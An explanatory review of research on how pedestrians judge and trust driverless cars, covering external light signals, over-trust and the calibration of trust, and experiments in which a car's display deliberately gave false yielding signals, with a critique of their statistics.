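# Pedestrian trust in driverless cars: external signals, over-trust and false safety

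## How pedestrians judge an approaching car and what well-matched trust means

A driverless car, or automated vehicle (AV), drives itself while nobody has to watch the road. Pedestrians at crossings and junctions have to judge whether it will stop for them. With an ordinary car, they judge mainly from how it moves, and sometimes from a look or a wave from the driver. They can still see how a driverless car moves, but it has no driver to look or wave, so carmakers and researchers have designed external signals (lights, symbols, text and sounds) for people nearby. Research papers call such a signal an external human-machine interface (eHMI).

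Designers usually hope that external signals will make pedestrians trust the cars more. Extra trust helps a pedestrian who would otherwise wait at the kerb for a car that has already stopped, but harms one who steps out in front of a car that is not going to stop. Over-trust is more trust than the car's reliability warrants, and false safety is feeling safe in an unsafe situation. To judge whether a signal produces either, we need to know how pedestrians judge cars without it and what it means for their trust to match the car's reliability.

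### Reading a car from its movement

Movement cues, which many papers call implicit cues, are the information a pedestrian gets from a car's speed, distance and braking, without any signal. The basic cue is the gap, which researchers usually express as time to arrival, the car's distance divided by its speed. A car 32 metres away travelling at 25 kilometres an hour is about 4.6 seconds from the pedestrian, and so is a car 64 metres away travelling at 50.

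In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) modelled data from an experiment in which 20 people in virtual-reality headsets stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Some of the simulated cars kept a constant speed, while others began to brake as soon as they appeared and stopped four or eight metres short. The model had to reproduce four patterns found in earlier research. People accept a gap more often when the car will take longer to arrive. For the same arrival time, they accept it more often if the car is going faster, because a faster car is further away and its image grows more slowly in the eye. Once a car is yielding, the effect of speed tends to reverse, since pedestrians take a low speed close by as a sign that the car is giving way. They also cross more readily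 when the car stops well short of the crossing.

Wang and colleagues gave a simulated pedestrian imprecise vision and a dislike of looming objects, then let it learn by trial and error when to cross. It reproduced all four behaviours. They concluded that the preference for the faster car's gap, which earlier researchers had called a bias, might be a sensible adaptation to imprecise perception of distance and speed.

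Whether or not this habit is sensible, it leaves people with less time. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) analysed video of 284 vehicles approaching in real traffic and found that people stepped in front of faster cars with fewer seconds to spare than in front of slower ones. Before the pedestrian stepped out, 34% of the drivers had slowed enough for the time to arrival to increase, so those pedestrians were judging a quantity that changed as they watched. Movement cues are the main source of information at the kerb, but they are not exact.

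The driver's contribution is harder to measure. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich in late 2017. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of the drivers made a hand gesture. Among the pedestrians questioned straight after crossing, those in Leeds and Athens named the vehicle's behaviour far more often than the driver's, and about half of them reported using no information from the driver.

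In those interviews, 27% of pedestrians reported eye contact, but the observers had dropped it from their checklist after a pilot because they could not be certain when it had happened. According to *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, 84% of pedestrians surveyed at a zebra crossing without traffic lights said they tried to make eye contact with drivers. The figures need not conflict, since pedestrians may often try to catch a driver's eye but succeed, or need to, much less often. Lee and colleagues also limit their result to roads with a speed limit of about 50 kilometres an hour, and expect more gesturing at low speeds and where two road users block each other.

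In a later overview of a decade of research, *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer also find that movement comes first, and that glances and gestures become more frequent as road users get closer to each other. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, write that pedestrians first judge a car by its movement, then use the driver's eye contact or hand wave to confirm that judgment, especially when the situation is ambiguous.

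Without a driver, pedestrians therefore lose this confirmation but can still judge the car's movement. How much the loss matters must depend on the street. On an open road where one driver in twenty-five gestures, it is small. At a narrow junction where car and pedestrian both hesitate, a wave may be the only way to settle who goes first. Pedestrians do seem to look for the missing confirmation. In an experiment in *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle*, people deciding whether to cross were keener to check for eye contact with the person in the driving seat when the car was automated than when it was conventional.

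Pedestrians can also judge a car by what they already expect of it. Motamedi and colleagues cite one study in which pedestrians expected a fully automated car to always stop for them, and another in which people took more risks around the car because they believed it would readily yield. Pedestrians with these expectations over-trust the car even before its signal lights come on.

### Status signals and intent signals

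A status signal on the outside of a car shows only that the car is driving itself. An intent signal shows the next manoeuvre the car's software has planned, such as yielding. Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, compared the kinds of information a car might display. A status signal explained to pedestrians why there was no driver, and information about the car's intent brought further improvements. A display of what the car had perceived struck them as a gimmick.

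The distinction between status and intent signals matters for trust because they can mislead pedestrians in different ways. A status signal, which shows that the car is driving itself, normally looks the same whether the car is braking for the pedestrian or about to drive past. It is accurate as long as the car really is driving itself, but a pedestrian can still mistake it for a sign that the car will stop. An intent signal has to change with the manoeuvre, so it can be false about a particular crossing.

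According to Lee and Domeyer, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) asked in documents from 2018 and 2025 that an external signal match the car's motion, give other road users no advice, and use no more than about three messages. Under the rule against advice, a car may signal "I am stopping" but not "cross now", because its designer cannot foresee everything else on the street, such as another car in the next lane. ISO takes no position on whether cars need such signals, which researchers still dispute.

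Pedestrians see a car's signals alongside its movement. Participants in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) gave yielding a mean importance of 4.60, speed 4.48, distance 4.28 and time to arrival 3.80, all higher than any explicit cue on the vehicle. Whether they crossed in front of the car also depended mainly on whether it yielded, and five different exteriors made little difference. This suggests that a signal can add most while the movement is still ambiguous, when the car is far off or has barely begun to brake. Pedestrians are also least able to check the signal against the car's movement at those moments.

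### Trust, reliance and misuse

The vocabulary for judging trust comes largely from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A pedestrian's goal is to cross the road unhurt. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case stepping off the kerb. Beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the car, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A pedestrian may trust a car and still wait for a dawdling child, or distrust it and cross anyway to catch a bus.

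Misuse means relying on automation that is not trustworthy, and disuse means refusing to rely on automation that is. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. On a street, misuse means acting on a signal without checking it, such as stepping out because a light is on. Disuse would be staying on the kerb while the car stands still with its yielding light lit.

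Lee and See use three properties to judge whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is how well trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is over-trust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to one part of a system (functional specificity) or to one moment and situation (temporal specificity). A pedestrian with high functional specificity could trust a car's brakes but doubt its display.

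Suppose, to illustrate these properties, that a car yields to pedestrians 95 times in 100 by day and 70 times in 100 on a wet night. A pedestrian who always expects 95 has calibrated trust by day but is 25 points too trusting on a wet night, when the car fails to yield 30 times in 100, six times as often as she expects. Her trust lacks temporal specificity because it does not change with the conditions. Her neighbour expects 95 by day and 90 on a wet night, so he is still 20 points too trusting then. His trust has poor resolution because it falls by only 5 points when the car's yielding rate falls by 25.

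Trust that is correct on average can still be wrong at every crossing. If cars yield 95 times in 100 on a dry afternoon and 70 times in 100 on a wet night, someone who crosses equally often in both conditions and always expects 82.5 yields in 100 is right about the long-run average. But they are 12.5 points too wary in the afternoon and 12.5 points too trusting at night, and only the error at night can put them in front of a moving car. A light that looks the same in both conditions gives pedestrians no reason to lower their expectation to 70 on the wet night.

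The example so far covers only how often the car fails. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) applies Lee and See's model to pedestrians and also draws on an account of over-trust from Wagner and colleagues' work on robots. In that account, people over-trust a system when they underestimate how likely it is to fail, how serious the consequences would be, or both. The woman who expects 5 failures on a wet night underestimates the likelihood. Another person might know the true figure of 30 but underestimate the consequences, supposing that a car that fails to yield will at least have slowed to walking pace.

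The two errors multiply. If p is the chance that the car fails to yield and H is the harm to a person who has stepped out when that happens, the expected harm is p × H, or 0.30H on the wet night. The woman who expects 5 failures estimates it at 0.05H, a sixth of the real amount. The person who knows the failure rate but pictures half the harm estimates it at 0.15H. Anyone who makes both errors estimates it at 0.025H, a twelfth of the real amount. An experimenter who asks only "How likely is this car to stop?" will detect the error about likelihood but not the one about harm.

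### What a trust score, a feeling and a footstep measure

Experimenters cannot observe trust directly, so they use several indirect measures. Holländer and colleagues, for instance, asked participants after every simulated crossing to rate on five-point scales how safe they had felt, how much they trusted the display and how confident they were in the vehicle. The software also logged when each participant stepped onto the road.

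Trust questions measure an attitude, and the answer depends on whether the respondent is thinking of the display, this particular car or driverless cars in general. Felt safety concerns the whole situation. It can be high because the street is empty, or because it is simulated and nobody can get hurt, and it can be low when a perfectly reliable car passes close by. Stepping out is reliance, which is influenced by trust but also by hurry, the size of the gap and the sight of other people crossing. Researchers often time the step and call the result crossing initiation time. In the data that Wang and colleagues modelled, it ran from the start of the trial to the press of the button. A short time may reflect trust in the car, or it may reflect that the car stopped further back.

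These measures can give conflicting results for the same group of people. Lee and Domeyer report a German study by Harkin and colleagues (2025) at a junction with traffic lights, where a concealed driver made a turning car look driverless. Pedestrians and cyclists set off sooner in front of this car than in front of an ordinary one. They also turned their heads towards it more often, and they did not report feeling less safe. Their earlier starts alone would suggest that they trusted the car more, but the head turns suggest that they were also checking it more. This matters for judging misuse, because a person who sets off early but keeps looking is not trusting the car blindly. Only 18.7% of these pedestrians and cyclists had identified the car as automated, so the safety ratings may have had little to do with automation.

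Another weakness of questionnaires is that most trust scales were written for people who operate a machine. A pedestrian does not operate the car, did not choose it and cannot switch it off. In *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, researchers interviewed 36 people in China who had encountered simulated driverless cars in virtual reality, and warned that scales from the wider automation literature may miss what is distinctive about pedestrians' trust.

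### Higher trust as a design goal

Many design studies compare trust with and without a signal and report the higher score as a benefit. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment with pedestrian, cyclist and driver roles, participants rated their trust at 3.72 on average when the car had an external signal and 2.97 when it had none. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 75% of respondents trusted the car with the signal more and 80% felt safer around it. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), trust was also higher when the vehicles projected their intended path onto the ground, but it dipped while a vehicle was changing what it was doing, because people could not interpret the projection quickly enough.

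*How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023) reports an online survey of 731 people from December 2021. Respondents imagined crossing in front of an automated car on its own, and then with each of three communication systems, which short videos explained. BOLD consisted of LED bands on the car that used familiar road symbols. Alfy was an animated bus driver on the windscreen who spoke with a human voice and opened his arms when it was safe to cross. Sirocco was a row of roadside poles, connected to the vehicles, with traffic lights, loudspeakers and projectors. The researchers had designed all three to promote trust and expected them to do so. On a scale from 1 to 6, mean trust rose from 3.36 for the car on its own to 3.88 with BOLD, 4.00 with Alfy and 4.05 with Sirocco.

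The hypothesis held, but the result does not show whether trust was well calibrated. The survey did not specify how often the car would fail to yield, so we cannot tell whether a trust score of 3.36 was too low or 4.05 too high. A test of calibration has to specify that rate and vary it. Trust should be high for the invented car by day and clearly lower on the wet night, and a signal that raises trust by the same amount in both conditions does not help pedestrians tell them apart.

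Bonneviot and colleagues also showed participants videos of a dangerous situation, in which a pedestrian was crossing in front of a stopped car when a second car overtook it and the system flashed a warning. Mean trust stayed at about 4, and willingness to cross was between 3.35 and 3.49. The researchers called that willingness abnormally high, inferred that participants would on average cross despite the warning, and took this as a sign of over-trust.

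The data support a weaker conclusion. The average answer was just below 3.5, the midpoint of the 1-to-6 scale. The trust question had also been reworded to ask whether the indication of danger would give a general feeling of trust when crossing, so someone who was glad of the warning could agree and still stay on the kerb. The same respondents rated the systems about 4.6 for letting them understand whether to cross. The trust question was also about the automated car, although the danger came from the overtaking one.

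The answers about ordinary crossings are better evidence of over-trust. With Alfy or BOLD on the car, respondents were more willing to cross where there was no pedestrian crossing (2.82 and 2.71, against 2.38 for the bare car). With Sirocco, they were slightly more willing to look at a phone or chat while crossing (2.33 against 2.14). These shifts are small, and respondents only imagined crossing in front of the car, but a trust score alone would have shown the change that produced them as a pure gain. Bonneviot and colleagues set out to raise trust but ended by recommending that designers introduce some distrust, for instance by telling pedestrians about the car's technical limits.

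## A display that gave one wrong message in twelve crossings

To see whether people's trust in a signal is well calibrated, an experimenter has to make the signal fail. Holländer and colleagues did this in 2019, when they knew of no published experiment on pedestrians' over-trust in driverless cars. In virtual reality, 18 people each met the same car twelve times. For half the participants, the car's display contradicted its movement once.

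Each run began on the pavement of a simulated street. After about three metres a waste container blocked the way, so participants had to step into the road, where a banknote lay as an extra incentive. As they reached the container, a driverless car appeared 39 metres away, travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, and would arrive in about 4.7 seconds if it did not slow down. A display on its front grille showed a green person if the car was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was going to drive on. The experimenters had explained both symbols beforehand.

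Nine participants always saw a correct display. The other nine saw a wrong one in the ninth run, after eight correct runs in which they could learn to rely on the display. The experimenters alternated between two errors, so about half of the nine saw a green person on a car that kept driving and the others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped. Only the first error could have led someone to step in front of a moving car.

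### Nine people and one contradiction

The display matched the car's behaviour in 207 of the 216 runs. In all 207, people crossed when they saw the green person and waited when they saw the yellow hand. They could have been following either the display or the car, because the car braked when it showed the green person and did not brake when it showed the hand. Only the nine runs in which the display contradicted the car separate the two cues.

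In those nine runs everybody waited. The people who saw a yellow hand on a stopping car told the experimenter that they had stayed back because of the hand. The people who saw a green person on a car that kept coming also stayed on the pavement. The first group followed the display over the car's movement and the second did the reverse, but one cautious rule would produce both results, which is to cross only if the display and the movement both indicate that it is safe.

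Holländer and colleagues conclude that pedestrians take displays into account, even faulty ones. The people who obeyed the false yellow hand, and so waited unnecessarily, support that conclusion. But nobody stepped out because of the false green person, and no collision occurred, so the experiment recorded no misuse in the one situation where it could have been dangerous.

The contradiction unsettled people. The experimenters counted slowing down, pausing or changing one's mind as hesitation, and seven of the nine hesitated in the ninth run. But the reported rates for the last four runs imply only one or two hesitations in the 27 crossings after the error. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how long they took to step out during those four runs.

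Holländer and colleagues also write that a malfunction leads people to ignore the display. The later crossings cannot show this, because the display and the car agreed again in all of them. The ratings count against it, since trust in the display, felt safety and confidence in the car all fell in the ninth run and recovered in the tenth.

### Averages that point the other way

The statistical evidence for this fall and recovery is weaker than it looks. Holländer and colleagues tested for an effect of the error by comparing all of one group's ratings with all of the other's. In the table, z measures how far the result is from what would be expected by chance alone, and the effect size is z divided by the square root of the number of observations.

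| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Group that saw the error | Group that did not | z | Effect size as published | Effect size from 216 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.31 | 3.88 | −2.21 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Trust in the display | 4.44 | 4.13 | −1.48 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Confidence in the car | 4.01 | 3.56 | −2.75 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

The group that saw the error gave higher ratings on all three questions, but Holländer and colleagues take the significant differences in safety and confidence as proof that a single malfunction severely affects both. If the error did cause these differences, the faulty display made people feel safer.

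A simpler explanation is that the nine people in one group happened to give higher ratings than the nine in the other. The error could not have caused the whole 0.43 gap in felt safety, because the group that saw it would have had to rate each of the last three runs about 1.7 points above the other group, which averaged 3.88 out of 5. Most of the gap must therefore have been there during the first eight runs, when both groups saw correct displays. The comparison could also barely have detected a fall in ratings. Even if everyone who saw the error had dropped from 5 to 1 only in the ninth run, their twelve-run average would have fallen by just a third of a point.

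The published effect sizes are also too large. They match z divided by 3, the square root of the group size of nine, but the test compared 108 ratings with another 108. Dividing z by the square root of 216 gives values between 0.10 and 0.19, which are small by the usual convention. Holländer and colleagues call the published values for safety and confidence strong. Even the corrected values treat twelve ratings from one person as if they came from twelve people, so the significance levels also overstate the evidence.

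The remaining evidence is the run-by-run pattern. Average ratings in the group that saw the error fell sharply in the ninth run and rose again in the tenth. A proper test would compare each person's rating in run eight with their ratings in runs nine and ten. The pattern is believable without that test, given how many people hesitated, but it rests on nine people and three ratings, each from a single question. The averages also combine people who saw a dangerous error with people who saw a harmless one. Because the median rating of trust in the display was already 5, many people's ratings could return to their earlier level but not rise above it.

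Holländer and colleagues' other reason to suspect over-trust came from the questionnaire at the end. Only two of the 18 participants said that the car had not behaved as they expected, and both had seen the error. The other seven people who had seen a display contradict a car said that the car had behaved as expected, and nobody told the experimenter that either the display or the car had made a mistake. They may still have noticed the contradiction, since most of them had hesitated at the time, and people told the experimenter that their confidence in the display had fallen drastically in that run. The question was a single yes or no about the car, asked after twelve runs, eleven of which had gone as announced. Someone who blamed the display, or who thought one error did not change the overall answer, could reasonably have answered yes.

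### Faults in a third of the trials

A single error doesn't show whether a display fails rarely or often. Three years later, in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) compared how 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77 responded to six faults in 18 encounters. The participants watched on-screen videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 kilometres an hour. They imagined they were about to walk across an empty parking space and pressed a key when they would no longer do so.

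On a cyan light bar in the windscreen, a steady light meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would yield. In a correct trial, the car either drove straight on with the steady light, or began to turn into the parking space with the sweeping light and was meant to let the pedestrian go first. In a faulty trial, the patterns were swapped. The sweeping light did no harm when the car drove straight past, because the car never entered the space. The dangerous fault was the steady light on a car that turned in. The light still correctly indicated that the car was driving itself, but the yielding signal never came on.

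Participants completed a twelve-question trust scale, scored from 1 to 7, three times. Mean trust was 4.75 before they knew the scenario and rose to 5.32 after 18 correct trials. After a second block of 18 trials, six of them faulty, it fell to 4.04, below its starting level. Perceived safety dropped from 5.69 to 4.22. Participants also rated themselves slightly more watchful of the signal after the faults, at 91 out of 100, up from 88.

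Trust fell when reliability fell, as it should. It is harder to say whether it fell far enough, because a rating out of seven doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of correct signals. The final score of 4.04 was almost exactly the middle of the scale, although the signal had just been wrong one time in three. That would be a very bad record on a road, but participants were watching a video and risked nothing by rating the signal generously.

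Older participants gave higher trust ratings throughout, averaging 5.17 against 4.29 for younger participants, and felt safer. Hensch and colleagues see a tendency towards over-reliance, which worries them because older pedestrians react more slowly and suffer worse injuries. The evidence for this tendency is mixed. Older people's ratings of the signal's usefulness fell less after the faults, but the rise and fall in trust did not differ significantly between the age groups. The older group's higher trust after the faults was therefore largely a continuation of its higher trust before them. Hensch and colleagues suggest that people who have to rate a whole block from memory may lose track of how many faults there were, and recommend asking for ratings after every trial.

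The experiment shows that repeated faults can pull trust below its starting point, but not whether trust would recover or how long that would take. Participants rated their trust straight after the block that contained the faults and never saw a further run of correct signals. The paper also reports ratings rather than crossing decisions.

### Trust that grows with practice

The other half of the cycle, the growth of trust, doesn't require a fault. Hensch and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which trust in an external signal rose steadily over three sessions spread across three weeks. That growth is justified if the signal works every time. *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) reports growth that is harder to justify.

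In one part of the virtual-reality study, 18 people had to cross a two-lane road while driverless cars came past at 50 kilometres an hour, at most 40 metres apart in each lane. Every car showed a yellow light pattern that meant it would not yield. The experimenters told participants that the cars had emergency brakes and that whether they stopped was random. In fact, a car braked whenever somebody stepped out in front of it.

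Each person did this three times, and in all 54 runs a car had to make an emergency stop. Between the first run and the third, the average time on the pavement fell from 25.07 to 17.86 seconds, and trust rose from 3.28 to 3.67 on a five-point scale. There were four collisions. After the experiment, eleven people said they would wait in a real street like this one, and five said they would cross, one of whom said the car would stop anyway.

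Colley and colleagues interpret this as quick habituation, but two features of the design weaken that interpretation. The stream of cars never ended, so participants who obeyed the signal could not complete the task, and the emergency stops are weaker evidence of recklessness than they seem. The three runs also always came last, after six other crossings, so people may have become faster partly because they were used to the headset.

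Still, what the participants learned was partly right. The cars signalled that they would not yield and then stopped, so it was reasonable to trust the brakes more than the light. That trust would have been better calibrated if it had also reflected the collisions, but average trust rose over a series of runs in which the brakes failed to prevent four of them.

People also rely more on a working signal as they get used to it. In *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024), 24 people crossed a virtual road on three days within one week, with and without a pulsing light that meant the car was yielding. Felt safety rose from 1.77 on the first day to 2.38 on the third, on a scale from −3 to +3, and people said the light increasingly influenced their decision to cross. The light never gave a false message, so people were relying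 on a reliable signal. But if it failed after a week of use, pedestrians may be relying on it more than they did when they first saw it. Participants in the study by Holländer and colleagues had only eight runs before the display failed, all in one session of about 45 minutes.

### Whether trust should come back so fast

Holländer and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered quickly because it has high temporal specificity, meaning that it follows the display's reliability from one moment to the next. The recovery may also be a sign of over-trust, with people forgiving an error they should have learned from.

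To choose between the readings, it helps to work out what a sensible learner would do. A pedestrian who starts with no idea how reliable the display is could keep count and apply Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for this situation. It estimates the chance that the next message will be right as (correct messages + 1) ÷ (all messages + 2). After eight correct runs, she expects the display to be right 9 times in 10. The error lowers her estimate to 9 in 11, or 82%. One more correct run raises it to 83%, and by the end of the twelfth it is 86%. With no further errors, it would return to 90% at run eighteen. A pedestrian who arrived already convinced that such displays almost never fail would hardly have changed her estimate.

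Unlike these two people, someone who believes that the display broke briefly and has since been repaired would lose trust steeply and regain all of it within one run. That belief would be justified if people could see what made the faults come and go, for example if the display failed only in heavy rain. But nothing in the experiment marked the ninth run as different, and one later correct run was no evidence of a repair.

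Another explanation is that the ratings did not measure expectations. Participants who gave a low safety rating to a car that contradicted its own display and a high one to the next car may have been accurately describing two separate encounters. They may have answered the trust question in the same way. An experimenter could find out whether expectations had changed by asking participants how many of the next hundred displays would be right. The 2019 evidence establishes neither well-calibrated trust nor over-trust.

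Later results make the recovery itself more credible. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), trust also dropped when the signal failed, then quickly recovered, although some participants had walked out in front of the car. Hensch and colleagues also describe a temporary drop after a single fault in a 2021 experiment.

In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, Eisele, Kraus and colleagues (2025) showed participants videos of an approaching driverless car and asked them to indicate when they would start to cross and, repeatedly, how much they trusted the car. Trust fell sharply after a car failed to yield. In later trials, crossing behaviour soon returned to what it had been, but trust took longer to recover.

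This differs from the 2019 pattern, in which the ratings recovered within one run. The failures also differed. Holländer and colleagues had the display contradict the car, whereas Eisele and colleagues found that a signal that stayed dark drew attention to the car's failure to yield. A car that does not stop may be more alarming than a display that is wrong about what the car will do.

For safety, the order in which trust and crossing behaviour recover matters more than the speed. If people step out as before while still reporting less trust, their lower trust scores are a poor guide to how careful they are at the kerb. Their behaviour need not be reckless, since people can set off early and still keep checking the car, as the pedestrians and cyclists at the German junction did. But a researcher who had only the questionnaires would think these people were more cautious than their crossing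 times showed.

Research on robots gives some reason to expect trust to recover more slowly, and some reason to worry that people get used to repeated faults. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust in a robot fell from 70.59 to 64.24 on a standard questionnaire after the robot broke it without explanation. When the robot gave an explanation, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. A display on a passing car has no time to give one. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews work by Nesset and colleagues in which the first failure reduced trust the most and later ones reduced it less. It also reviews an experiment in which people's trust in a robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed constant. Holländer and colleagues cite a similar finding by Itoh and colleagues, whose participants became less sensitive to malfunctions as they encountered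 more of them.

If pedestrians behave the same way, that is a better argument for over-trust than a quick recovery after one rare fault. Such a recovery can be reasonable, because a display that is wrong once in ten thousand crossings deserves nearly all the trust it had before. But if trust keeps rising while the error rate stays the same, and each further error reduces it less, then it is growing with familiarity rather than reliability. An experimenter could test for this by waiting until trust had recovered, showing the green person again on a car that keeps driving, and counting how many people stepped out the second time. None of the nine people in 2019 faced that second test.

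## A yielding light on a car that did not yield

Participants in a larger experiment did face a dangerous false signal. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), by Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 60 students and university staff, aged 18 to 35, each tried to cross a simulated street in Leeds on foot 50 times. Projectors showed the street around them in a room nine metres by four, and they could see their own bodies. In two of the 50 trials, the car switched on its yielding light but kept its speed.

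### Eighteen true lights and a false one

In every trial, a blue driverless car came round a blind bend at 48 kilometres an hour. In eight of every twelve trials it braked to stop three metres from the participant, and in the other four it drove past without slowing. A thick white light band around the car's top edges and on its grille pulsed in six of the eight yielding trials and stayed dark in all other trials. Participants had read on the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that an unlit car might or might not yield. The first failure trial came after three blocks of twelve trials, and the second came after a fourth block. Before the first failure, each participant had seen 18 lit cars, all of which had yielded.

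For half of the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after. Braking began 33 or 43 metres away. The early light came on when the car was about 46 or 56 metres away and still travelling at 48 kilometres an hour, and the late light when it was about 21 or 31 metres away and had slowed to about 40. The early light predicted braking that pedestrians could not check for another second, while the late light confirmed braking they could, in principle, already see.

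In 2019 de Clercq and colleagues found that people were more willing to cross when a signal came on before the car braked than when there was no signal. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected that people used to this early light would also step out more often when the light came on but the car did not yield. To compare the groups fairly, they switched on the false light for everyone when the car was 38 metres away.

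In the first failure trial, 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were on the road when the car passed. The share was about the same in the late-light group (9 of 25) and the early-light group (10 of 28). In the twelve earlier trials in which an unlit car drove past, only four people had been on the road at all. The car moved exactly the same way in those trials, so the light accounts for nearly all of the difference.

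Holländer and colleagues saw nobody step out in 2019, but only four or five of their participants faced the dangerous error. Even if each had a 36% chance of stepping out, the chance that none of them would is between one in nine and one in six. An online study by Lau and colleagues (2022) is consistent with the Leeds result. Tian and colleagues summarise it as showing that people may trust a signal too much, and use the car's movement too little, when the two contradict each other.

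### What fits into 2.8 seconds

At 48 kilometres an hour the car covers 13.4 metres a second, so it reached the participant about 2.8 seconds after the false light came on. The lane was 4.19 metres wide, which takes 3.0 seconds to cross at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second. Even a person who started crossing as soon as the light came on would have been in the lane when the car arrived.

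That person would not have been hit, though. The car was 1.90 metres wide, so if it drove down the middle of the lane, its path ran from about 1.1 to 3.0 metres from the near kerb. Someone who started at once would have cleared the path after 2.2 seconds, and someone who started more than two seconds after the light would not have reached it when the car arrived. Anyone who set off between about two-thirds of a second and two seconds after the light would have been in danger, and that is when someone who took a moment to register the signal would start walking. Starting at once would not protect a slower walker. At one metre a second, a pedestrian who reacted instantly would be 2.8 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, directly in front of it.

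Watching the car would have helped only pedestrians who waited. After one second, a car braking at three metres per second squared, the harder of the two rates in the experiment, is 1.5 metres behind where it would be without braking, which is hard to see from 25 metres away. After two seconds the difference is six metres. The early-light group had learned to expect braking a second after the light, so it would have become obvious to them that the car was not braking only when it had almost reached them.

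Emergency braking would prevent some of these collisions. Suppose the car detects a person the moment they step off the kerb, takes half a second to apply its brakes and then slows at eight metres per second squared, about the most that good tyres allow on dry asphalt. It could stop for anyone who stepped out within about 1.5 seconds of the light coming on. If someone stepped out after two seconds, the car would hit them at about 37 kilometres an hour. Kaleefathullah and colleagues also expect automatic braking to make such failures less severe, by an amount that depends on how early the car detects the pedestrian.

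### What the failure changed

In the failure trial, average trust fell to 1.64 out of 10 in the early-light group and 2.38 in the late-light group. It then recovered quickly, as in 2019, but not completely. The master's thesis on the same experiment, *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), gives averages for the blocks before and after the first failure. The table combines trials from both braking distances. Its last two rows show how far past the kerb people had walked 7.5 seconds into a trial, when the car was still between 0.5 and about 1.25 seconds from stopping.

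| Yielding cars only | Early light, before | Early light, after | Late light, before | Late light, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, light on (1 to 10) | 8.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Trust, light off (1 to 10) | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Metres past the kerb, light on | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Metres past the kerb, light off | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At that moment, people were barely off the kerb if the light had stayed dark, but with the early light they had on average passed the middle of the lane, in front of a car that had not yet stopped. That car was yielding, so they saved time, which is the benefit designers hope for. The same habit of crossing before the car had stopped put a third of them in front of the car that did not yield.

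After the failure, people trusted lit cars less and walked out later in front of them, but they treated unlit cars as before. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had functional specificity, because they blamed the light and not the car's driving. This was sensible, since only a lit car had misled them.

The early-light group lost more trust, and both groups ended at 6.9. Both still stepped onto the road sooner in front of lit cars than unlit ones. In the video experiment by Eisele and colleagues, crossing behaviour recovered before trust did, but in Leeds both remained somewhat lower over the next twelve trials.

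### Five people in the second failure

When the light failed a second time, five of the 25 people in the late-light group were on the road as the car passed, compared with none of the 28 in the early-light group. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the early-light group had learned from the first failure to wait a little after the light came on and check that the car was slowing. That group had time to do this because their light came on long before the car stopped. The late-light group had less time, so pausing to check would have lost them most of the light's benefit, and perhaps they never learned to pause.

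Kaleefathullah and colleagues offer this plausible explanation as speculation. Their evidence is that the early-light group stepped out later after the first failure than before it. But the late-light group did too, and both changes were statistically significant, so stepping out later cannot by itself explain why only one group stayed safe.

The late-light group may also have had more risk-takers from the start. According to the thesis, all five people hit by the car in the second failure had also been hit in the first. The researchers excluded seven people from the analysis for stepping in front of cars too often, and five of them also came from the late-light group. People were assigned to the groups alternately, and with about 30 in each, a few more risk-takers can easily end up in one group.

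The statistical evidence is weak in any case. If the groups did not differ, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.02. The thesis used a significance threshold of 0.01 and found no significant difference, while the published paper used 0.05 and found one. Five people are too few for designers to conclude that an early light is safer.

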